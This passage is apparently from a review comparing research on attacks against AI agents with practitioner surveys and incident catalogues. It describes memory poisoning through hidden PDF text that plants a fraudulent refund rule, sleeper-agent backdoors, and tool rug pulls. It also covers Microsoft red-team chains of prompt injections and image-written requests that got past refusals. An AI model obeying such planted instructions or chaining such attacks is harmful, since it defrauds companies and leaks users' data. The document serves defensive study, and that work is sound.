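Chu's grid has seven rows, one for each layer of an agent system. The foundation layer is the trained model, and the cognitive layer is its reasoning and planning. The memory layer is whatever the agent stores and retrieves. The tool execution layer covers the agent's calls to browsers, databases or payment systems and the results they return. The coordination layer is communication between agents. The ecosystem layer covers the add-ons, software packages and model files installed before the agent runs, and the governance layer covers the logs and oversight that let people hold someone responsible.

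Separating the layers is useful because someone choosing defences needs to know which layer an attack enters. A filter that reads only the user's prompts, for example, cannot detect a false entry in the agent's memory.

The columns sort attacks by the time between planting and harm. The fastest attacks, such as an ordinary jailbreak, finish within a single call to the model. Others take several turns but finish within the session. In the third column, the attacker plants something in memory in one session and it takes effect in a later one. Chu gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that receives a PDF containing tiny text, which tells it to remember that a certain user's refunds above $500 need no checks. The agent saves this in its notes. Six weeks later, in another session, it reads the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, yet the log of each session looks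 routine.

The fourth column covers two different kinds of attack whose timing doesn't depend on sessions. The first is a backdoor in the model's weights, which may stay inactive for thousands of sessions until it is triggered. The second is drift, in which exposure to biased information slowly changes an agent's behaviour. Drift can occur without an attacker, so the column includes some failures with no adversary.

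Chu made 144 assignments from the 116 papers, because some papers belong in more than one cell.

| Layer | Same model call | Same session | Later session | Not tied to sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Cognitive | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
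| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

The main finding is that research is thin in the bottom right corner of the grid, where the coordination, ecosystem and governance layers meet the two slow columns. Those six cells contain 9 assignments, or 6.3% of the total, whereas an even spread across all 28 cells would put about 31 there.

An even spread is a convenient reference point, but there is no reason to expect or want one. Nobody has argued that slow drift in governance deserves as many papers as jailbreaks. The number of papers expected in the corner also depends on how Chu divided the layers. The foundation and cognitive layers share the same neural network, and another researcher might well have treated them as one. The grid would then have 24 cells, and the corner's even share of the same papers would rise to 36.

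The row and column totals give a better comparison. The three upper layers have 38 of the 144 assignments, and the two slow columns have 39. If an attack's speed were unrelated to its layer, the corner where they overlap would contain about 10.3 assignments (38 × 39/144). It contains 9. Slow attacks make up 24% of the work on the three upper layers and 28% of the work on the other four, which is hardly a difference in a sample this small. The corner is thin because researchers have written little about slow attacks at any layer or about the upper layers at any speed. There is no sign of an additional shortage specific to the corner.

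### How the coding rules affect the corner

Chu coded all the papers alone, and the rules for doubtful cases move papers out of the slow governance corner of the grid. When a paper's layer was unclear, Chu assigned it to the lower-numbered one, towards the model and away from governance, and when its speed was unclear, to the faster column. These rules may explain why Chu describes 16 of the 116 papers as about governance and alignment while the governance row has only 11 assignments.

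The definitions of the slow columns matter even more for the ecosystem layer. A paper belongs in the third column only if the attack writes to memory, and in the fourth only if the attack sits in the model's weights or training data or there is no planted attack. Truong-Le and colleagues describe rug pulls, in which a tool works normally during inspection and turns malicious later, perhaps a month after installation. These attacks are slow in the ordinary sense, but Chu's rules put them in a fast column if they leave memory and weights alone. A model file with a backdoor could count as an attack on either the ecosystem or the foundation layer, and the rule for doubtful cases assigns it to the foundation layer. We can therefore infer little from the 1 and the 0 in the ecosystem row about whether researchers study slow supply-chain attacks.

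Chu did not always follow these rules. One worked example is a 2024 study of sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Chu notes that the attack involves no memory write but still counts the study once in the column for attacks that require one. The study also appears in three other cells, including one in the corner.

Other choices make the corner look fuller. The exception for recent papers on thin topics should have raised its count. Chu acknowledges that two of the three papers in the corner's governance cell for attacks not tied to sessions, including the sleeper-agent study, are mainly about hidden behaviour in model weights. Without them, the corner would have 7 entries. The busy tool-execution row also contains some studies of agents that break into other people's software, which is misuse of an agent rather than an attack on one.

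Chu tested the finding by randomly dropping papers and moving them between cells, and the corner's share stayed below 9%, so a few careless decisions did not produce the result. The coding rules themselves still could have, as Chu concedes, because random changes don't imitate a rule that always moves papers in the same direction. A second coder using different rules for doubtful cases would be a more useful check than thousands of random trials.

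### Whether the neglected attacks are the worst ones

Chu also makes the stronger claim that the corner contains the most severe threats, and that research effort therefore falls as severity rises. If true, this would come close to proving a blind spot. But Chu describes no scale for severity and gives no scores, so severity can't be correlated with the paper counts.

The claim rests on three examples of severe threats: covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misalignment, where an agent's own goals depart from what people intended. Only misalignment clearly belongs in the corner, and in Chu's account it needs no attacker. Corruption of long-term memory belongs in the memory layer, which is outside the corner, and Chu's lists of research gaps and recommended defences put covert collusion in the two fast columns.

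The real cases in the survey also fit the claim poorly. In one, a malicious email add-on called postmark-mcp secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Chu places attacks of this kind in the ecosystem layer but within a single session, so they too fall outside the corner. Chu also writes that tool execution has the largest body of documented real attacks on deployed agents. It is the second most studied of the seven layers, so research effort and recorded harm coincide there.

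There is still good reason to worry about slow attacks, because monitoring one session at a time can miss them, as in the refund example, and that may make them more damaging. Testing this would require rating the likely harm in each cell without knowing the paper counts, or collecting data on losses from real incidents. Until then, the grid shows where there are few papers, but not whether the missing ones would have been the most useful.

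### Memory poisoning

The reviews seem to disagree about how thoroughly research covers attacks on agents' memory. Baek and colleagues list memory poisoning among the topics their 22 studies concentrate on, and Truong-Le and colleagues found it in 21 of 98 sources, the same number as tool attacks. Chu, however, considers attacks that persist through memory a major gap.

Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate attacks that poison a collection of documents an agent searches, such as a company's help pages, from attacks that get the agent to write something false into its own memory, to be recalled in another session. Truong-Le and colleagues put both kinds in one class, and Chu puts both in one row of the grid. That row is one of the fuller ones, with 25 assignments, but only 6 are in the column for later sessions.

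The more detailed coding by Truong-Le and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Of the 34 attacks in their memory class, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls something. But only 10 of all 284 attacks (3.5%) enter through the agent's process for writing its own memories and then take effect on recall, compared with 6 assignments (4.2% of the grid) in Chu. Some of those 10 may be planted and recalled within one session.

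Research covers poisoned document collections well, but few papers study attacks that persist across sessions in an agent's own memory. Chu's count of papers on these memory attacks doubled from 3 to 6 when the search was extended from April 2025 to April 2026, although the exception for thin topics made it easier to include recent papers. This growth suggests that the literature is thin mainly because the attack is new.

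Research on the supply chain has changed in a similar way. It looks thin in Chu's grid, with 12 of 144 assignments, but skills and supply-chain attacks make up 18% of the attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues recorded. Their search ran three months longer and included terms specifically for these attacks. Even in Chu's survey, the number of papers on fast ecosystem attacks rose from 4 to 8 in the final year, mostly because of work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The agent supply chain as a whole no longer seems neglected, though parts of it may be.

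### What counts as a successful attack

Many papers can study a class of attack without providing good evidence of what happens when an attack succeeds. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a web page telling a shopping agent to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger.

- Model compromise means that the hostile text changes the model's response. The model might write that it will buy the card.
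- Agent compromise means that the attack changes the agent's goal, stored state, plan or chosen action. The agent might select the payment tool and fill in the order.
- System impact means that the attack causes a harmful, unauthorised or lasting change that someone can verify. The shop has charged the account and the stranger has the code.

For example, an attack can stop at the first level because the model agrees to the purchase but then loses track of it, or at the second because the bank blocks the payment. A published success rate may refer to any of the three levels.

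Three studies in the review show the range. AgentDojo checks for changes in its simulated environment. A study of an attack called AiTM intercepted messages between agents. One of its tests measured whether the agents changed their answers to multiple-choice questions as the attacker wanted, which affected nothing outside the conversation. MAMA measured how much invented personal information one agent could extract from another. Baek and colleagues do not report how many of the 22 studies reached each level. A company could learn more about its risk from those counts than from the number of papers on each attack.

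### Single agents and short tests

Sixteen of the 22 studies and ten of the 11 benchmarks tested agents working alone. The other six studies tested several agents in different arrangements, and results from one arrangement do not carry over to another. For example, AiTM found that chains, in which each agent passes its output to the next, were especially vulnerable to message interception, while MAMA found that they were among the arrangements that leaked less private information. These findings are compatible because the attackers had different powers and goals, but a company running a chain of agents cannot learn from them whether chains are safe in general.

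Baek and colleagues also found less work on attacks that last across sessions and on attacks that exploit the people supervising an agent, for example by wearing them down with requests for approval.

Baek and colleagues included only studies with public artefacts, which probably affects their results. A set of hostile prompts is easy to release, but a test that runs for weeks on a company's own agents, with its customers' data in their memory, is much harder to release and may never qualify. The selection could therefore make short tests on single agents look more dominant than they are. Baek and colleagues say that the gaps they found are in 22 studies and do not establish gaps in the whole field.

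Two of the reviews contradict each other about benchmarks. Chu lists ten for agent security and concludes that none tests attacks in either of the slow columns, so nobody can measure progress against slow attacks. Baek and colleagues list two, AgentPoison and AgentLAB, that do test lasting compromise. Chu discusses AgentPoison as an attack but doesn't list it as a benchmark. AgentLAB appeared in February 2026, two months before Chu's search ended. It tests manipulation over many steps, and one part plants false memories and then exploits them in a later scenario.

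Chu's own grid contains a third counterexample, BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoors in language models that Chu counts in the column for attacks not tied to sessions. It tests models rather than agents, but if that disqualifies it, it is hard to see why it belongs in a survey of agents. The claim that no benchmark tests slow attacks was wrong when Chu made it. A weaker claim, that very few do, is consistent with both reviews. Chu recommends that a test of memory attacks include at least five session changes between planting and harm, which is a good standard for a realistic test but a strict one for deciding whether any test exists.

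Chu also judges how hard each gap would be to fill, which may help explain why the gap exists. Chu considers building cross-session benchmarks an engineering problem, since the components are available. Detecting gradual misalignment, or collusion in a code nobody has seen before, would take basic research. These are one author's opinions, but if they are right, the shortage of cross-session benchmarks can be fixed, and the appearance of AgentLAB is some evidence for that. The shortage of work on covert collusion would be more excusable because the problem is harder.

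### Defences and recovery

Seven of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues examined tested a defence. This count does not show whether the defences worked or whether attackers had a chance to adapt to them.

Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. In 382 of these, nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. Of the 278 tested pairs, they rated the protection strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. About 5% of the 660 pairs therefore have strong protection backed by a test. Some of the untested safeguards may work well, but a company choosing between them has little evidence to use.

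Attacks that have been studied repeatedly can still lack a published defence. Chu found no published defence for seven of the 28 cells in the grid, and three of those cells are in the foundation layer, which has more attack papers than any other. One of the three, which covers attacks on the model that last through a session, has nine papers. However, Chu's list of defences comes from a small set of academic papers and leaves out any that companies have built but not published.

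The most uneven numbers in the three reviews are about what defenders do after an attack succeeds. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 452 safeguards by purpose.

| Purpose of the safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contain the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correct what the attacker changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recover afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

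The count of 2 for recovery makes the gap look larger than it is. "Recovery" means keeping audit trails, revoking access, notifying the people affected and similar activities, while cleaning a poisoned memory or removing a bad software package counts as correction. Truong-Le and colleagues also mention audit logging under both detection and recovery, so some safeguards could have been coded as either. Their coders agreed on a safeguard's purpose 69% of the time, but chance agreement is common because more than half of all safeguards are preventive. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.41. It is safer to combine correction and recovery, which together account for 16 of the 452 safeguards, or 3.5%. It would take a great many coding errors to turn that into a large share.

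This shortage matters most for slow attacks, because stopping the attacker does not undo them. In Chu's refund example, even if the company found and deleted the PDF, the agent would still have the false note in its memory. Someone would have to find the note, work out which refunds it had influenced, and check whether the agent had passed it on to others.

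## What practitioners say about the attacks researchers assume

Attack papers assume that an outsider can change a company's training data, send its model thousands of queries or read its parameters. People who build and run AI systems know whether an outsider could do these things to their own systems. They know less about how often attacks happen, because they can report only the ones they notice.

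### What organisations feared and what they had met

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked 28 organisations which of eleven attacks would affect them most. Ten chose data poisoning and six chose model stealing. Only two chose ordinary adversarial examples, the subject of about half the conference papers from 2019 to 2021. None chose attacks on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies.

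Poisoning may have come first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its worries. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine learning. Ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

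Two years later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered. Twenty-four (17%) said they had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system at work, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Of the other 19 answers, nine were blank or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, and four concerned ordinary cyberattacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

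Even some of those five are doubtful. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One was a vague remark about retrained systems giving false outputs. The two clearest were reports of job seekers spamming a recruitment system and of sabotage by a partner's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation.

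Respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Those who had experienced a circumvention were not measurably more worried, although there were only 24 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Concern may therefore come partly from reading the research. The survey also asked about the six attacks that had ranked highest in 2020. Siva Kumar and colleagues had taken those attacks from a published list, so practitioners were choosing from options that researchers wrote, and some agreement with the literature was inevitable.

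### The access that attacks need

Practitioners can describe who has access to their systems even if they have never noticed an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, therefore surveyed 271 of them in mid-2023 and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. The table splits evasion, the use of adversarial examples, into two versions. Attribute inference means inferring a sensitive property of the training data from the model's parameters.

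| Attack | Access the literature assumes | Systems that give outsiders this access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Change the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Change the training data and later submit inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Submit inputs and read the model's parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Submit inputs and, for some methods, see outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit chosen inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
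| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Read the model's parameters | 4.8% |

These are percentages of all 271 respondents. A quarter of them skipped at least one of the four main questions about access, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six threat models apply in practice, because some systems allow the access that each attack needs. They also conclude that researchers often assume too much access for the attacker, because most systems don't allow it and many papers assume more queries or more control over training data than attackers usually get. Both conclusions apply to white-box attacks, which are a real danger to the 4% of systems exposed to them but tell us little about the risk to other systems.

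The figures for poisoning and backdoors leave out several indirect routes. Among respondents who said outsiders could not reach their training data, about 42% took at least 1% of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before collection. Of all respondents, 48% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor. The table also counts only third parties, so it would exclude the sabotage by data labellers reported in 2022. The supply chain, which nobody chose as the top threat in 2020, may expose more companies to these attacks than direct access does.

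Respondents who knew more about AI security did not restrict access more than others did. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the application may determine access instead. If so, a company with little exposure could become more exposed when it launches a new product.

### How much access is enough

Grosse and colleagues found that most systems open to queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number, while the attacks in most papers required a number in between. Since a system with no limit also allows an attack that needs 500 queries, it is more useful to count the systems that allow at least as many queries as an attack needs. Their figures allow this calculation.

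| Queries the attack needs | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Systems that allow enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 29–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 24–29% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 17–24% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 16–17% |

The lower figure in each range includes only systems that certainly allow enough queries. The higher figure also includes systems whose query limit falls in the same band as the number of queries the attack needs.

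The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, which about a quarter of the systems would allow. Their assumptions are therefore less unrealistic than they seem when each query range is compared separately. The criticism is stronger for model stealing, where the attacks in 26 of the 40 papers needed more than 1,000 queries. Companies can easily add a limit where none exists, as Grosse and colleagues point out, so attacks that need few queries are likely to stay useful for longer.

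The mismatch over training data comes partly from the questionnaire. In an earlier review, the attacks in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers and 20 of the 32 backdoor papers altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues report that few respondents took that share of their data from public sources. But the printed questionnaire had no option between 10–15% and 25–50%, so someone whose data was 20% public could not answer accurately.

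Researchers probably still assume that attackers control too much data here, though for a different reason. An attacker who can edit some public data does not control all of it. A company that takes half its training data from the web may expose much less than 10% of the total to any one attacker.

### Whether most businesses need special defences

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that adversarial attacks are unlikely in most business settings. It advises most companies against paying for robust models, which resist such attacks but cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

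The argument starts from a calculation. Suppose a fraction p of inputs are attacks, an ordinary model has accuracy A, and a robust model has accuracy A − z. Suppose also that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs as often on attacks as on other inputs. If we ignore training costs and assume that all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth using when z < pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model's accuracy must be less than 0.95 percentage points lower.

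Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, their equation gives a break-even point of

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

In the same example, the robust model could lose 8.7 points if k were 10, and almost 48 if k were 100. So a bank that loses $10,000 to each successful fraud and $100 to each ordinary error should reach a very different conclusion from a company that sorts holiday photos.

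The claim that attacks are improbable rests on the value of p, which Raff and colleagues did not measure. They rated three types of attack at three levels of attacker knowledge using their own judgment. They considered white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do damage, and they rated black-box and grey-box poisoning unrealistic. They thought model stealing and inversion were possible but could be addressed without a robust model, for example by adding carefully chosen noise to protect individual records. Only black-box and grey-box evasion seemed realistic enough to them to justify a robust model.

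The survey of 271 practitioners supports doubts about white-box attacks, since few systems expose their parameters. It gives less support to doubts about poisoning, because many companies collect public data that an attacker could reach. But this access doesn't show that anyone tries to poison the data, so such attacks could still be very rare.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that ordinary precautions would have dealt with most of them. The review left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Tay. But the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined contained simple, manual tricks. The review is therefore better evidence that many companies can manage without robust models than that nobody will manipulate their AI systems.

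In one of the eight cases, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or in-person registration for such a system. They exempt governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products from their general advice. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close easier routes.

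### What Microsoft's red team found

A red team attacks its own organisation's products, or a client's, to find weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had conducted by October 2024. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image.

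The team also combined weaknesses in one operation. It used prompt injections in a language with little training data to find the names of a product's internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Another product processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could use a malicious video file to access internal resources without manipulating the model.

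These examples support the complaint that researchers too often test a model in isolation. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user, although ordinary users can also trigger harmful output by accident.

However, they do not report how often each technique succeeded or how many times the team tried it. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams, found that industry teams often face tighter operational constraints than academics. A team under time pressure will learn more about quick attacks than about slow ones. Many attackers are also short of time, but a patient spy or fraudster may not be.

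The industry accounts also come from overlapping groups of people. Siva Kumar, who led the 2020 interviews, co-wrote Microsoft's 2025 account, which cites Apruzzese and colleagues to support its lesson about gradients. One of those colleagues, Hyrum Anderson, had earlier worked at Microsoft. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a conference talk about a red-team exercise at the company, Anderson (2021) had already called access control and permissions the most significant protection for machine-learning systems. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected teams would be.

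### Newer studies and what respondents can notice

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what agents may do, cites an enterprise poll in which 88% of organisations reported a "confirmed or suspected" agent security incident in the previous year. That figure deserves little weight because it combines confirmed incidents with suspicions. In the 2022 survey, only 5 of the 24 reported circumventions described attacks on machine learning. If the same fraction of the poll's incidents were attacks on agents, 88% would become about 18%. We do not know that the fraction is the same, but the example shows why researchers need to ask what happened in each reported incident.

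More careful studies have trouble recruiting practitioners from industry. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers invited 76 people who had worked on red-teaming language models. Only 3 of the 16 from industry agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the other 60. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, so the study reveals more about academic practice than about companies.

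*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners decide what an agent may do. The researchers recruited survey respondents online and screened them by asking whether they had noticed agents asking for permission. This screening makes sense for a study of permission decisions, but it makes the sample a poor guide to people who let agents act without asking, whose systems may be the easiest to manipulate.

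Nobody has found a way to account for attacks that respondents miss. Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 practitioners to rate how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged about 50, with a quarter below roughly 25 and a quarter above 75, and the researchers considered them too uninformative to use. Ordinary faults can also look like attacks. One respondent to the 2022 survey described something "kind of like a poisoning attack" but said a badly configured filter had caused it.

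Companies' own documents provide little of the missing information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that few safety evaluations tested the whole agent rather than the underlying model. Eight had known incidents or reported security concerns. The documented incidents were mostly in browser agents and related to prompt injection, but these may be the easiest cases for outsiders to demonstrate.

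### Which findings carry over to agents

The preference for simple attacks probably carries over to agents. An attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary language, and Microsoft's team wrote its injections by hand. Conventional security should matter even more, since an agent with access to email, files and payments can do more damage when its permissions are too broad. Whole systems also still need testing, because an agent's tools and stored data give attackers ways in that do not exist when a researcher tests the model alone.

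The finding that outsiders rarely see a model's parameters applies less well to agents. A company may keep its agent private but build it on a model that anyone can download. An attacker could develop an attack on the public model and then try it on the agent, though this is harder than attacking a model directly. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. But a 33% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

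The survey's access figures do not apply to systems that use AI agents. A quarter of the respondents in 2023 gave outsiders no access to their data, model, inputs or outputs. If one of those companies now uses an agent to read invoices, any supplier can send it text, so an attacker needs no account and no queries. The closest match in the survey is the 7% of systems that let outsiders submit inputs but not see outputs, which Grosse and colleagues wanted researchers to study more.

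Low estimates for poisoning do not apply to agents' memories either. Raff and colleagues recommend digital signatures to detect changes to labelled training data, but a signature cannot show that a note was false when the agent wrote it. In Chu's refund example, the agent itself saved the attacker's instruction, so a signed copy would pass the check.

The low rate of reported attacks is the least useful finding for understanding long-horizon manipulation. The surveys of 2020, 2022 and 2023 were mainly about attacks on models, and hardly anyone had deployed agents by then, so respondents could not have described them. A new survey would still have to do more than ask people what they had noticed, because staff at the company in the refund example would see two routine sessions six weeks apart and could honestly answer that nobody had attacked them.

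## What catalogues of AI incidents record and omit

Surveys of practitioners and incident catalogues both omit attacks that nobody notices. Catalogues also omit some events that people did notice, because someone has to publish each event, a curator has to find and accept it, and a coder has to describe it correctly.

### How an event becomes an entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a harm to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, and a record of it must survive. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

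The losses at each stage multiply, so an event with an 80% chance of passing each stage has a 26% chance of entering the database, while one with a 50% chance at each stage has less than a 2% chance. These percentages are invented to illustrate how an attack that is only somewhat harder to notice, explain and report can become about 17 times rarer in the record.

Attacks on AI agents can go unrecorded in AI incident catalogues because their effects resemble ordinary problems. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the company will probably record it as payment fraud. Unless someone investigates why the agent accepted the invoice, the record will not mention AI.

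Many events that people do recognise never become public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered reports of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on X, notes that confidentiality may stop developers inside companies from sharing transcripts. Less technical users may not realise that they have seen anything unusual. But security researchers want to publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams released separate ways of breaking AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. A company that lost money to an attack in that period would have had little reason to announce it.

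Curators find only some of the incidents that become public. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, and Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the database misses a growing share of incidents.

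Coding can lose information about the incidents a catalogue includes. Public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), while developers and the companies using their systems keep the detailed data. A coder may know that an agent leaked a file without knowing whether the hostile instruction arrived that morning or two months earlier. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes some uncertainty about cause, extent and severity as unavoidable.

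### What each catalogue counts

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played an important part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. They usually can't record an attack that the system's own defences stop, such as a hostile message blocked by an email assistant's filter.

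Editors normally leave out proof-of-concept attacks that hurt nobody. They file a paper showing that a model is vulnerable as an "issue" instead of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of such issues and called the database's definition of an incident "eventy". These rules probably created part of the gap that Piao and colleagues found between papers and incidents.

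The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 but estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries summarised a pattern across many users.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards largely without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. Articles that appear more than four days after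 an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a breach reported in March and explained in June could count twice. The page says in one place that the monitor finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds 30.

The monitor measures news coverage more directly than harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gained share of coverage over time, some lost it, and others came and went. A change in an attack's share of entries may therefore reflect only a change in what editors found newsworthy.

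MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, which catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and includes case studies. Since September 2025, MITRE has rated the evidence for each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. One real use is enough for the highest rating, so the rating does not measure how common a technique is.

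ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and the training organisation EC-Council later counted 57. This increase does not necessarily mean that attacks became more common. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 20 case studies to a project involving 16 companies. Five of the companies were banks, and several others sold security products.

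The table compares these sources with the Agent Incident Registry.

| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Treatment of a demonstration with no victim | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm | Usually excluded | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | An event in the news | May count as a hazard | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique, with separate case studies | Counts as evidence for the technique | 57 case studies |
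| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event, campaign or flaw | Included, but coded apart from harm | 487 records |

The figures for the first two catalogues come from Mengesha and colleagues and date from the first half of 2026. Adding the four totals would be meaningless because the entries describe different things and many events appear in more than one catalogue.

### How the Agent Incident Registry was built

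Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources for events involving AI agents, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation, and excluded another 52 leads from the statistics for not meeting this requirement.

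A quotation shows that someone made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Kumar and colleagues rated 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which relied on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all of them. The second person could see the first's choices, so the check could catch mistakes but not measure how often independent coders would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

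The registry leaves out ordinary text-only jailbreaks, which a large share of papers on language models study. It therefore cannot provide h, the share of incidents, for a fair comparison with those papers.

Its main advantage is that it records how an event became public separately from whether anyone suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
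| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The five exceptions in the disclosure and demonstration rows show why the two questions need separate fields. In one research demonstration, code under the researchers' control ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

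### Why 38% is not a risk estimate

The overall share of records with realised harm depends on the mix of records, so it can change without any agent becoming safer or more dangerous. If Kumar and colleagues had found another 200 responsible disclosures, with the same 1% rate of realised harm, the share would have fallen from 38% to 27%. If they had excluded disclosures and demonstrations, it would have been 89%.

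The shares within each class also do not measure risk. Failures with no adversary mostly become public when they have done damage, because somebody usually corrects an agent's harmless mistake and carries on. The 95% for this class therefore does not mean that 95% of agents' mistakes cause harm.

A single prolific publisher can also change the share of records that involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues separately examined the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and found realised harm in 81 of them, or 24%. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of these records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site's records the share would be 31%, and without those from the ten largest sources it would be 40%.

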